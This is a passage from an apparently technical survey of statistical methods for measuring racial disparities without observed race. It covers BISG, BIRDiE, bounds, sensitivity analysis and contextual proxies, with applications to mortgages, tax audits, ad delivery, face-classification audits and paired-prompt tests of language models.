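These two opposing effects help explain why earlier studies disagree. Xin and colleagues cite two mortgage studies, by Baines and Courchane in 2014 and Zhang in 2018, that found larger racial gaps with BISG than with self-reported race. Greenwald and colleagues found that inferred race understated the gap in small business loan approvals. Voicu's 2018 study of mortgages found that the gap could also shrink, depending on how the analyst used the probabilities. Mixing narrows the measured gap in all these settings, but the link between labels and neighborhoods can widen it, by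 an amount that varies with the market and the outcome.

### Party and age among North Carolina voters

In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) ran a similar test on a larger set of inference methods, using 19,998 North Carolina voters. They chose roughly equal numbers of white, Black and Hispanic voters, with smaller samples of Asian voters and others, and matched them to their party registration and age. In this sample, 20.4% of white voters and 73.3% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 percentage points. White voters were also 4.3 years older on average.

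| Method | Gap in Democratic registration | Gap in average age |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 52.9 points | 4.3 years |
| BISG, hard labels | 28.9 points | 1.6 years |
| BISG, weighting | 22.2 points | 1.0 years |
| pyethnicity, hard labels | 27.2 points | 3.8 years |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard labels | 33.8 points | 10.3 years |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with pyethnicity for unlabeled voters | 26.7 points | 4.2 years |

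Pyethnicity is a neural network trained on names from voter files, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small language model from Anthropic. Across the methods tested, hard labels understated the registration gap by 36% to 65%, and weighting understated it by 58% to 81%. Only BIRDiE, which estimates race and the outcome together, came close. Its main estimates were within three points of the true gap.

Chen and colleagues' formula predicts the poor result for weighting. Black and white voters with the same surname in the same neighborhood often belong to different parties, and weighting misses most of that difference. More informative probabilities help only partly. The loss was 81% when BISG used surnames alone and 58% when it also used census tracts.

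Hard labels understated the racial gap in party registration but overstated the gaps in mortgage approvals. A likely reason is that party registration depends heavily on race even among neighbors, while loan approvals also depend on income, which varies between neighborhoods.

More accurate race labels did not necessarily produce more accurate estimates of disparity. When Pipal and colleagues combined BISG with answers from language models, the share of voters labeled correctly rose from 74% to 78–79%, but estimates weighted by the combined probabilities still understated the registration gap by about half.

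### When a language model declines to answer

Much of Claude Haiku's apparent advantage in accuracy came from skipping the hard names. Its labels were correct for 89.3% of the voters it labeled, which makes it appear to be the most accurate method in the study. But it labeled only about half of the voters, refusing to classify 21% and answering "Unknown" for 29%. Pyethnicity's labels were correct for 90.0% of the voters that Haiku labeled, and for 94.1% of the same number of voters when the comparison used its highest-confidence predictions.

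Haiku labeled 82% of Hispanic voters but only 33% of white voters and 25% of Black voters. The missing labels alone would leave fewer people to compare but would not necessarily bias the gaps. More seriously, the Black voters it didn't label were older than those it did. Those marked "Unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters.

Pipal and colleagues could separate this problem from mislabeling because they knew everyone's race. They split the error into two parts:

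- Selection: the true gap among labeled voters − the true gap among all voters
- Misclassification: the measured gap − the true gap among labeled voters

Among the voters Haiku labeled, the true age gap was 8.7 years instead of 4.3, so selection added 4.4 years. Haiku's mistaken labels added another 1.6, bringing the measured gap to 10.3. Giving the remaining Black voters more weight would not fix the selection error, because younger voters would still be overrepresented among them.

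One possible explanation is that distinctive first names are more common among younger people, which would make older Black voters harder to identify, but the study could not confirm this. In contrast, the Black voters Haiku explicitly refused to classify were younger than average.

Using pyethnicity's labels for the people Haiku left unlabeled almost eliminated the error in the age gap, but it made the registration gap less accurate because it added pyethnicity's mistakes. An auditor who uses a language model to infer race should therefore report how many people it left unlabeled and try to find out how those people differ from the rest.

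The request can also affect who gets a label. In a smaller test, adding each voter's county to the full name reduced the share that Haiku labeled from 54% to 31%. In another test, asking for "ethnic or cultural background" instead of race reduced it from 50% to 1%. These results come from one state and from particular models, and newer models may leave different people unlabeled. Auditors should compare methods on the same people, since a method can appear more accurate because it labels only the easy cases.

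### Auditing ads without individual records

Online advertising is harder to audit because platforms give outside auditors only totals. To test whether a platform's algorithm steers ads by race, auditors run two ads at the same time for the same audience and compare who sees them. Both ads face the same competition from other advertisers and the same mix of people online, so a difference in who sees them suggests that the algorithm caused it. Earlier audits of this kind found that Meta delivered job and housing ads unevenly by race and gender even when the advertiser targeted everyone equally.

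Audits of ad delivery usually rely on voter lists that include race, which only a few states publish. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann found that when auditors infer race instead, ignoring errors in the inferred labels can hide real differences in delivery.

Suppose an auditor runs two ads to an audience with equal numbers of people labeled Black and white. If every label were correct, 60% of the people who saw the first ad and 40% of those who saw the second would be Black, a difference of 20 points. Now suppose 25% of the people labeled Black are white and 15% of those labeled white are Black, and the algorithm treats them like other members of their true group. The share of viewers labeled Black would then be 56% for the first ad and 44% for the second, a difference of 12 points. If 100 people saw each ad, the 20-point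 difference would be statistically significant at the 5% level, but the 12-point difference would not.

Many corrections for errors in inferred race require each person's outcome and probability of belonging to each group, which the ad platform doesn't reveal. Imana and colleagues instead estimate the error rates for the targeted audience and model how those errors affect the inferred race of the people who saw each ad. They tested the correction on simulated ads, using error rates from a real population. The corrected analysis detected differences that the uncorrected one missed, particularly when few people saw the ads or the true difference was small.

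The correction needs error rates from data that include people's true race. It also assumes that everyone with the same inferred label is equally likely to be mislabeled. If the algorithm favors people in rich neighborhoods, where BISG often labels Black people as white, the error rate among people who see an ad could differ from the rate in the whole audience.

Errors in inferred race can also affect efforts to correct a disparity. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta built a system that adjusts the delivery of housing, job and credit ads to reduce differences between groups. The system uses BISG to estimate the racial makeup of the people who see an ad. Imana and colleagues could not tell from Meta's description whether the system accounts for BISG's errors. If it doesn't, and those errors make the differences look smaller than they are, the system may not reduce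 the differences enough.

### The dispute over Ally Bank

The best-known enforcement case that used BISG is the 2013 case against the car lender Ally. The CFPB and the Justice Department alleged that Ally's loan pricing discriminated against minority borrowers. Ally had to pay $98 million, including $80 million for consumers. Similar cases followed against Honda and Fifth Third Bank in 2015 and Toyota's lending company in 2016.

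Critics questioned whether inferred race was reliable enough to justify such large payments. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee called the CFPB's work "junk science" in a 2015 report. Critics could also cite Baines and Courchane's finding that BISG overstated disparities in mortgages. An association of consumer lenders had commissioned that study, but Zhang later reached a similar conclusion.

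The objection is reasonable, but evidence from mortgages can't show that the regulators overstated the disparity at Ally. The direction of the error depends on how the outcome varies between and within neighborhoods, and car loan interest rates may vary differently from mortgage approvals. Chalavadi and colleagues, whose company developed a competing model, argue that lenders using BISG may instead understate their disparities because BISG labels many minority borrowers as white.

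According to Imana and colleagues, a study of Uber users by Rieke and colleagues found that estimates based on inferred race could substantially overstate or understate the size of a disparity but might still reveal its direction. Such an estimate could justify investigating a lender more closely, but it is much weaker support for a particular payment, which depends on the disparity's size.

Errors in the size of a measured disparity also matter when a rule sets a cutoff. Colorado's draft rule for life insurers sets the cutoff at a five-point gap in approval rates. If 15% of the people in one labeled group and 25% in the other were misclassified, a true gap of seven points could appear as 4.2 points, and the insurer would not have to investigate.

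## Estimating or bounding a disparity without observed race

Hard labels and weighting can each misstate a gap by more than half, and an auditor without true labels usually can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. Some alternatives produce a single estimate that is often better, but they require a different assumption about how names relate to decisions. Others produce a range of possible gaps, which is wide if the auditor assumes nothing and narrower if the auditor knows the race of even a small share of people in the file.

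### Surnames as an instrument

Suppose 200 people from one neighborhood apply for a loan, and they have only two surnames between them:

| Surname | Applicants | Probability of being Black | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80% | 54% |
| B | 100 | 10% | 68% |

All other applicants are white. Weighting assumes that race makes no difference to the decision among people with the same surname in the same place. Under this assumption, Black and white applicants named A would both have an approval rate of 54%, and those named B would have a rate of 68%. The overall rates would be 56% for Black applicants and 65% for white applicants, a gap of 10 percentage points.

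BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), the method proposed by McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, swaps the roles of race and surname. It assumes that the surname makes no difference among people of the same race in the same place. Black applicants then have one approval rate, b, whatever their surname, and white applicants have one rate, w:

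0.8b + 0.2w = 54%

0.1b + 0.9w = 68%

The solution is b = 50% and w = 70%, a gap of 20 points. Both answers fit the file perfectly, so the auditor has to choose between the assumptions on other grounds. If D is the decision, R race, S surname, G place of residence and X any other recorded characteristics, and ⊥ means "is independent of," the assumptions are:

- Weighting: D ⊥ R | S, G, X
- BIRDiE: D ⊥ S | R, G, X

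Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument. The surname is related to race but, by assumption, has no other connection to the decision once place and the other characteristics are held constant. Real files contain thousands of surnames and only a few racial groups, so they provide far more equations than unknowns. The method is unreliable when surnames barely distinguish the groups, because the equations are then nearly identical.

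McCartan and colleagues use party registration to illustrate the choice between weighting and BIRDiE. Weighting requires Black and white voters named Smith in the same area to be equally likely to register as Democrats. BIRDiE instead requires white voters named Smith and white voters named Thomas in the same area to be equally likely to do so, which is much easier to believe.

An auditor could solve the equations by least squares, which finds the rates that fit them best overall. But with few people in each area, this can produce impossible results, such as a negative approval rate. BIRDiE keeps every rate between 0% and 100% and can share information between areas. In outline, it works as follows:

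1. BISG gives each person a set of group probabilities.
2. The model uses these to make a first estimate of each racial group's outcome rate.
3. Bayes' rule updates each person's group probabilities using that person's own outcome.
4. The model re-estimates the rates from the updated probabilities, then repeats the third and fourth steps until the results settle.

In the example, applicant A starts with an 80% probability of being Black. By the end, that probability is 74% if the lender approved the application and 87% if it refused. Weighting by the updated probabilities gives exactly the BIRDiE estimate.

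McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voters whose self-reported race they knew. The true gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters was 54.6 points. The estimated gap was 16.8 points with weighting, 26.5 with hard labels and 48.8 with BIRDiE, so BIRDiE's error was about 85% smaller than weighting's. Pipal and colleagues tested BIRDiE on the same outcome in the same state, and it came within three points of the truth. The evidence is strong for party registration but doesn't establish that BIRDiE works as well for loans.

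### When names affect the outcome

BIRDiE's assumption fails if the decision-maker reacts to names. Suppose the lender in the example refuses more people named A because of the name, whatever their race. Black and white applicants with the same surname then have the same chance of approval, as weighting assumes. The true gap is 10 points, but BIRDiE estimates it at 20.

The assumption can also fail when the racial categories are too coarse. If a lender approves Korean applicants more often than Vietnamese applicants, surnames will help predict approval among Asian applicants even if nobody at the lender looks at the names.

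An auditor can partly check for this problem by sorting surnames into narrower groups and adding those groups to the model. McCartan and colleagues used nine groups, based mainly on birthplaces in the 1930 census and a list of about 3,000 Asian surnames. Among North Carolina voters of the same race and county, surname group was only weakly related to party registration. Adding the groups changed the estimated registration rates by one point on average and by 3.6 points at most.

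The researchers then applied BIRDiE to 17.1 million tax returns for 2019 to estimate how use of the home mortgage interest deduction differs by race, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record. About 10.6% of white filers and 12% of Asian filers claimed the deduction, compared with 6.5% of Black filers and 4.6% of Hispanic filers. A smaller share of Black filers have mortgages, which was enough to explain their lower rate. But Hispanic filers' rate was 2.5 percentage points lower than their share with mortgages would predict.

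BIRDiE can also estimate error rates. An auditor can treat the combination of decision and repayment as a single outcome with four possible values, estimate how common each value is in every racial group, and calculate each group's false negative rate from those estimates. This requires repayment, like the decision, to be unrelated to surname among people of the same race who live in the same place.

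*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) offers a simpler version that regresses loan decisions on the race probabilities for all applicants at once, without Bayesian modeling. Because it doesn't treat each area separately, the basic version also assumes that where applicants of the same race live doesn't affect their chance of approval. That is unlikely in lending, since richer neighborhoods tend to have higher approval rates. The paper cites a simulation by Pace in which a similar regression correctly measured a fee based on race but not a fee based on neighborhood income.

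Fisher and colleagues instead estimate race from surnames alone, which avoids the assumption about place but makes the results less precise. In a test based on 2023 mortgage applications in Los Angeles, the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates fell from 10.6 percentage points with weighting to 2.2 with their method. Part of the improvement came from adjusting the race probabilities for income. Public mortgage records contain no surnames, so the test was partly synthetic and is weak evidence that real surnames meet the method's assumption. Fisher and colleagues work for Stratyfy, a company with a commercial interest in the subject.

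Both methods need accurate race probabilities. Chasalow and colleagues note that probabilities from list-powered BISG can also be used as inputs to BIRDiE, which could then work in countries that don't publish names by race.

### What the data allow without an assumption

An auditor who doesn't trust either assumption can calculate the range of gaps consistent with the data, which is called partial identification. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) derives these ranges for approval rates and error rates.

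Suppose 100 applicants share a surname and a neighborhood. The lender's file shows that it approved 70 of them, and census data imply that 60 are Black and 40 are white. If x is the number of Black applicants it approved, the totals determine everything else:

| | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | x | 70 − x | 70 |
| Refused | 60 − x | x − 30 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

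No entry can be negative, so x must be between 30 and 60, and the approval rate for Black applicants is between 50% and 100%. If x is 30, the lender approved every white applicant, and their approval rate is 50 points higher than the rate for Black applicants. If x is 60, the lender approved 10 of the 40 white applicants, and their rate is 75 points lower. Weighting gives x = 42, which makes both rates 70%.

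The general rule, known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, applies among people with the same proxy values, such as the same surname and address:

max(0, P(D = 1) + P(R = r) − 1) ≤ P(D = 1 and R = r) ≤ min(P(D = 1), P(R = r))

To find the lowest possible approval rate for a group, the auditor adds up the lowest possible number of approvals across all surnames and places, then divides by the group's total size. The highest possible numbers give the upper limit. With two groups, the auditor can calculate the widest and narrowest gaps directly from these limits. With more groups or additional assumptions, a computer has to search for them. More applicants of the same kind would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from having no data that link race to decisions.

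Better proxies narrow the range of possible disparities. Suppose one neighborhood has 95 Black and 5 white applicants, and the lender approved 70 of the 100. Another has 5 Black and 95 white applicants, and the lender approved 80. The Black approval rate across both must be between 65% and 75%, and the white rate between 75% and 85%. The white rate is therefore between 0 and 20 points higher, so the auditor can't rule out equal rates even with proxies this informative.

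Information that predicts the decision also narrows the range of possible disparities. For example, if the lender approved everyone with a certain surname and address, it approved every Black applicant among them. Kallus and colleagues tried assuming that the relationship between race and approval changes only gradually with income, but this narrowed the range only slightly.

A test of the method on 14,903 mortgage applications used income, county or both to predict race. The ranges always contained the true gap, but they were wide and all included zero. The data lacked surnames, which would probably have helped, but later tests with both names and addresses also produced wide ranges.

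A wide range accurately shows what the data can establish, and it could stop a regulator from basing a large payment on a doubtful estimate. But a lender could also use it to dismiss a real disparity. If the auditor has good reason to believe more than the totals alone show, reporting only this range leaves out useful evidence.

### Adding a few true labels

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found a way to narrow the range when researchers know the race of some of the people. They estimate the gap twice, once by weighting and once as the slope from a regression of the outcome on the probability of being Black. In the example with two surnames, the estimates are 10 and 20 points.

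Let Y be the outcome, B equal 1 for Black people and 0 for everyone else, and b be the estimated probability of being Black. In a large sample with accurate probabilities:

weighting estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

regression estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

Here the gap is the rate for Black people minus the rate for everyone else. The covariance in the weighting formula is positive if the outcome is more common among Black people than among others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The covariance in the regression formula is positive if, among people of the same race, the outcome is more common for those whose names and addresses suggest they are Black. If both are positive, weighting gives too small a gap and regression too large a gap, so the true gap is between the two estimates. If both are negative, weighting gives too large a gap and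 regression too small a gap, and the true gap is still between them. If the signs differ, the estimates are either both too large or both too small, so the true gap is outside the range between them.

The researchers can use the labeled sample to test the signs of the two covariances, so they don't have to assume that either is zero. They still need accurate race probabilities, and the people with labels must resemble those without.

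### Who the IRS selects for tax audits

Elzayn and colleagues used this method to study IRS tax audits. They had 148 million returns for 2014 and estimated taxpayers' race with BIFSG. To check the two conditions, they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that included race. Both covariances were positive, and matches with voter records in six other states gave similar results.

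The IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Weighting gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points, while regression gave a gap of 1.34 points. The whole range between these estimates is well above zero, so the gap was large even though its exact size is uncertain. The bounds of Kallus and colleagues, by contrast, could not establish the direction of a disparity.

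Most of the gap was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports workers with low and middle incomes. Black claimants were between 2.9 and 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. Among people who didn't claim the credit, the estimated gap was only 0.10 to 0.18 points. That range is less reliable because the researchers couldn't establish the sign of one covariance for this group. In the North Carolina data, the true gap for these taxpayers was slightly above the supposed upper limit.

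The IRS selected claimants for tax audits through a largely automated process that did not use race. Differences in unpaid tax did not explain the gap, since Black claimants were audited more often than others who had underreported similar amounts. Elzayn and colleagues looked for the cause by building their own selection algorithms using tax audits of randomly chosen people. Random selection mattered because ordinary tax audits reveal mistakes only on returns the IRS already chose to examine.

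The result depended on what the algorithm was designed to find. The IRS's main program for these claimants looks for people who receive too much in refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. A simulated algorithm with this goal selected Black claimants more often than others, while one designed to find the most unpaid tax in total selected them less often.

Claimants with the most unpaid tax were disproportionately not Black and often had unreported business income. Only part of what they owed came from excess credits, so an algorithm that looks only for excess credits ranks them too low. Returns from Black claimants appeared more likely to break the rules on which children a taxpayer can claim, and those mistakes mainly affect credits.

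Switching the algorithm's target to total unpaid tax would recover more money from the same number of audited claimants, but each audit would cost more because business income is harder to check. The IRS keeps its algorithm confidential, so the simulations can't fully explain its choices, but they show that an algorithm that never uses race can produce a large racial gap because of the target its designers chose.

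### How many labels are enough?

The same method can bound gaps in error rates. For false negative rates, for example, the auditor applies both formulas only to people who have the outcome the model is supposed to predict. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues tested this on models that predicted whether people in six southern states would vote. They used 150,000 records per state and treated race as known for only 1,500 people. Their ranges were on average 3.8 times narrower than those of Kallus and colleagues and almost always showed the direction of the gap.

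An auditor with true labels for 1,500 people could also calculate the gap from those people alone. The result would be accurate to within several points for a common outcome such as voting, but far too imprecise for a rare one such as a tax audit, which only about eight of 1,500 randomly sampled taxpayers would have faced. So few cases would also make it hard to establish the signs of the covariances. The tax study could establish them because it had millions of labels.

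The source of the labels also matters. North Carolina voters differ from American taxpayers as a whole, so the tax researchers reweighted the voter data and checked other states.

### Testing how much error would change the result

When no labels are available, an auditor can ask how wrong the race probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. In *De-Biasing the Bias*, Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) developed such a sensitivity analysis for medical algorithms. For a weighted false negative rate, the result depends mainly on two unknowns, the average error in the race probabilities among patients the model missed and the average error among patients it correctly identified.

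Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease and the model misses 200 of them. On average, the race probabilities imply that 20% of both the missed and the identified patients are Black. The weighted false negative rate for Black patients is 40 / 200, or 20%. The true rate depends on the errors:

| Error in the estimated Black share | Black patients missed | Black patients identified | True false negative rate |
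|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| 5 points too low in both groups | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| 5 points too low among missed patients, 5 too high among identified patients | 50 | 120 | 29% |

Errors of the same size and direction cancel out here, even though they undercount Black patients by a fifth. Errors that are related to the model's own mistakes do much more damage. In general, if ε and ε′ are the average errors among missed and identified patients, then

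weighted rate − true rate = [(1 − weighted rate) × overall rate × ε − weighted rate × (1 − overall rate) × ε′] / (group's true share of patients with the disease)

The auditor chooses plausible limits for ε and ε′ and calculates the rate at each extreme. The group's share of patients may be available from earlier studies of the disease.

If the errors have the same sign among missed and identified patients, the weighted rate is wrong by at most (1 + weighted rate) times the relative error in the group's estimated share of patients with the disease. For example, if the weighted rate is 20% and the estimated share is 5% too high or too low, the maximum error is 1.2 × 5%, or 6 percentage points.

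Wastvedt and colleagues applied the analysis to SCORE, a tool that helps decide which women to test for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. They rebuilt it using Medicare insurance claims and tested it on 100,000 patients. The false positive rate, here the share of women without the disease whom the tool flags for testing, appeared to differ between white, Black, Hispanic and American Indian patients. (The researchers left out Asian and multiracial patients because they lacked accurate figures on how common osteoporosis is in those groups.)

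Some differences remained even when the estimated group shares were assumed to have large errors, provided those errors were unrelated to the tool's mistakes. But if the shares were off by 20% and their errors were perfectly correlated with the tool's mistakes, the possible ranges for all four groups overlapped, so the apparent disparities might not exist.

Wastvedt and colleagues consider such large errors very unlikely. They also see no reason why the tool's mistakes would be related to whether people have a name unusual for their race or live where few others share their race. This second judgment is more debatable, because BISG makes more mistakes about Black people in affluent areas, where patients might also be more likely to get a diagnosis. A reader who doubts the researchers' judgment can look up the result under a worse assumption, which is the main advantage of publishing the full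 analysis.

For very small groups, chance variation from limited samples may be a more urgent problem than errors in estimated race. It had the larger effect in most of one study's simulations.

### Contextual proxies

A decision can be evidence of race. If a lender refuses Black applicants more often, a refused applicant is more likely to be Black than an approved one with the same name and address. BIRDiE relies on its assumption about surnames to use this information. In *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) instead learn the relationship between race and the decision from records that contain both, and they call the resulting models contextual proxies.

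One method, cBISG, combines census counts for each area with labeled records of people there who had the same outcome. Another, MICSG, trains a machine learning model to predict race from the BISG probabilities, the decision and other information such as income.

An estimate of a disparity based on predicted probabilities of race can be unbiased even when individual predictions are wrong. This holds if, among people who received each decision, the average predicted probability of belonging to a group equals that group's actual share, a condition called mean consistency. Suppose a lender approves 700 applicants, of whom 15% are Black, and refuses 300, of whom 30% are Black. If the predictions average 15% and 30%, the auditor can infer that the lender approved 105 Black applicants and refused 90, an approval rate of 105 / 195, or 54%. Ordinary BISG probabilities can have the right average across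 all applicants but the wrong averages among those approved and those refused.

In a test on 1.46 million mortgage applications from five eastern states, MICSG estimated approval rates more accurately than BISG, particularly for Black and Hispanic applicants. In a second test on about 200,000 North Carolina voters, cBISG estimated party membership by race almost perfectly.

Both tests were easier than a real audit. The researchers trained MICSG on 70% of the applications, about a million records with known race, and tested it on the rest. An auditor who knew the race of a million randomly sampled applicants to a lender could measure the gap directly. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues argue that much less data can also help, but these tests don't establish how little would still help.

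They suggest that companies could ask customers about race after making decisions, to avoid the legal risks of asking beforehand. The answers would have to come from a representative group. If refused Black applicants are the least likely to respond, the model will underestimate how many refused applicants are Black, and will therefore underestimate the disparity.

### Choosing between the methods

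An auditor with no labels can start by calculating both the weighting and the regression estimates, which takes little extra work. If the two estimates are far apart, the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about names, and publishing only one of them would be misleading. If the auditor can collect labels, those from a few hundred randomly chosen people, with a high response rate, may be more useful than those from a much larger group of volunteers.

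| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Output | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRDiE | Names, addresses, decisions and census tables | Surname is unrelated to the decision among people of the same race and place | One estimate | Decision-makers react to names, or outcomes differ between granular groups with different names |
| Partial identification | Same as BIRDiE | Only that the race probabilities are accurate | A range | The range is too wide to show the direction of the gap |
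| Weighting and regression as bounds | Same as BIRDiE, plus some true labels | Both covariances have the same sign | A narrower range | People with labels differ from the rest |
| Sensitivity analysis | Race probabilities, model results and each group's share of the relevant cases | The true errors fall within the limits the auditor chose | A range for each assumed level of error | The auditor chooses limits that are too narrow |
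| Contextual proxy | True labels for people whose decisions are also known | Average probabilities are correct for each decision | One estimate | The labels come from a different population or from unrepresentative volunteers |

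## Test sets whose groups the evaluator chooses

Most chatbots don't ask users for their race, and many users never give a surname or address from which an auditor could infer it. Evaluators can instead build a test around groups they choose, by collecting photos of people whose attributes they know or writing prompts that state the user's demographic group. This avoids missing data, but the test can only reveal disparities among the groups they included. A test with no Vietnamese users, for example, can't reveal a disparity that affects them specifically.

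### Faces sorted by skin type

The best-known test of this kind is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which examined commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru first found that 79.6% of the people in one existing set of test photos and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. They then built a more balanced set from the official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

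They labeled each person's gender as it appeared to them. For skin they used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, and a dermatologist made the final decisions. They then merged the three lighter types and the three darker ones, which produced four intersections:

| | People (approximate) | Microsoft error rate | IBM error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 270 | 20.8% | 34.7% |
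| Darker-skinned men | 320 | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 295 | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's software misclassified the gender of 6% of all the faces, 11% of the women and 13% of the darker-skinned people. It was wrong about one in five darker-skinned women, a rate that can't be calculated from those three figures. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.7% of darker-skinned men.

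Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The difference suggests that being named in an audit pushed companies to improve. But the second test used the same photos as the first, so the gains on other faces may have been smaller.

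### Skin tone, race and the choice of scale

Skin type identified a group that the software served badly, but it may not have been the cause. For *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar and colleagues digitally changed the skin color in photos and found that this had little effect on the software's answers. They also cropped out the hair and found that it didn't explain the gap either. Their evidence suggested that the gap came from differences in the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks, and from makeup, which the software associated with women. A developer who only added darker skin tones to the training photos might therefore not have solved the problem.

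A test based on skin tone can also miss differences in error rates that a test based on ancestry would find. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms, which check whether two photos show the same person. Many wrongly matched photos of different people much more often for those born in East Asia or in East and West Africa than for those born in Eastern Europe. Several algorithms developed in China were exceptions, with low false match rates for East Asian faces. Because many East Asian people have light skin, an evaluator who compared only lighter and darker faces would have averaged many East Asian results with European ones.

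Race has the opposite weakness, since people who identify as Black have a wide range of skin tones. If a camera exposes very dark skin badly, the problem may not show in the error rate for Black people as a whole.

The choice of scale matters too. Thomas Fitzpatrick designed his scale in 1975 to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It originally had four types, all for white skin, and dermatologists later added two types for darker skin. The sociologist Ellis Monk developed a scale with ten tones, which Google released in 2022, partly to represent darker skin in more detail.

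An evaluator can change an audit's finding, without changing the software or the definition of "darker" skin, by choosing how many people of each skin type to test. Suppose software misclassifies 2% of people with Fitzpatrick type IV skin, 4% with type V and 24% with type VI. If the test set has 100 people of each type, the error rate for darker skin is 10%. If it has 240 people with type IV, 40 with type V and 20 with type VI, the rate is under 4%, and the software looks nearly as accurate as it does for lighter skin.

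A scale with more tones helps only if labelers agree on how to apply it. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann and colleagues, 2023) found that people could apply the Monk scale reliably, but labelers in different regions applied it in systematically different ways. Both scales also run only from light to dark. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) added a second dimension, from red to yellow, and found biases in datasets and models that lightness alone had not revealed.

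### FHIBE and labels people give themselves

The labels in *Gender Shades* were based on how the politicians looked to other people, and the politicians had not agreed to take part. Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in November 2025, uses paid volunteers who describe themselves. It has more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions. According to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*, participants were told about the project and its risks before they consented. In *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), Sony AI contrasts this with the usual practice of copying photos from the internet without consent or payment.

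FHIBE's participants reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry, among other things. According to Nature Asia, the dataset has more self-reported information than the 27 existing datasets its makers compared it with. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that it also covers cameras and surroundings, including lighting and distance from the camera. If a model does worse for one group, an evaluator can therefore check whether that group's photos were darker or taken from farther away.

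Recording details beyond demographic categories, such as hairstyle, can help explain a disparity. Sony's researchers found that some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns and traced the gap partly to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A test that recorded only gender would have revealed the gap but not this explanation.

FHIBE is still too small for many fine comparisons, averaging about 25 people per country or region. If a model fails for 10% of the people from one country, it would have to fail for about 42% of those from another before an evaluator had an 80% chance of detecting the difference. FHIBE has about five photos of each person, which helps, but much less than five times as many people would. Collecting such data is expensive, so a larger version may not appear soon.

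### Working through a pair of prompts

A language model can treat people differently based on words alone, so evaluators don't need to recruit participants. They write two prompts that are identical except for a detail that suggests the person's demographic group, and compare the answers. The method comes from studies of employers. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that résumés with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than similar résumés with typically Black names.

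Suppose an evaluator gives a model a résumé from "Emily Walsh" and asks whether to interview her. The evaluator then submits the same résumé from "Lakisha Washington." If the model recommends an interview only for Emily, the name may be the reason, but many models also give different answers when they receive exactly the same prompt twice. The evaluator therefore repeats the comparison with 1,000 résumés:

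| | Lakisha: interview | Lakisha: no interview |
|---|---|---|
| Emily: interview | 520 | 60 |
| Emily: no interview | 30 | 390 |

The model recommends an interview for 58% of the résumés from Emily and 55% of those from Lakisha. Only the 90 résumés with different answers reveal anything about the gap. If the name made no difference, they should split about evenly. A standard test, named after the statistician Quinn McNemar, measures how far they depart from that:

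z = (60 − 30) / √(60 + 30) = 3.2

A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If the evaluator had put the name Emily on 1,000 résumés and Lakisha on a different 1,000, the same 3-point gap would have given a z of about 1.3. Pairing the names on the same résumés removes the variation between strong and weak résumés, so the evaluator can detect much smaller disparities.

The result still applies only to these two names. The model might react to something about "Lakisha" that isn't true of other typically Black names. A convincing test needs dozens of names for each group, and the evaluator should check that the gap doesn't depend on one or two of them.

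### What a stated identity, a name and a dialect signal

Evaluators can indicate a person's group in several ways, and each tells the model something extra.

| Signal | Example | What else it may suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | "The applicant is a Black woman" | That someone is testing the model for discrimination |
| Name | Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington | Social class, age or immigrant background |
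| Dialect | "He usually works late" or "He be working late" | Education, region or informality |

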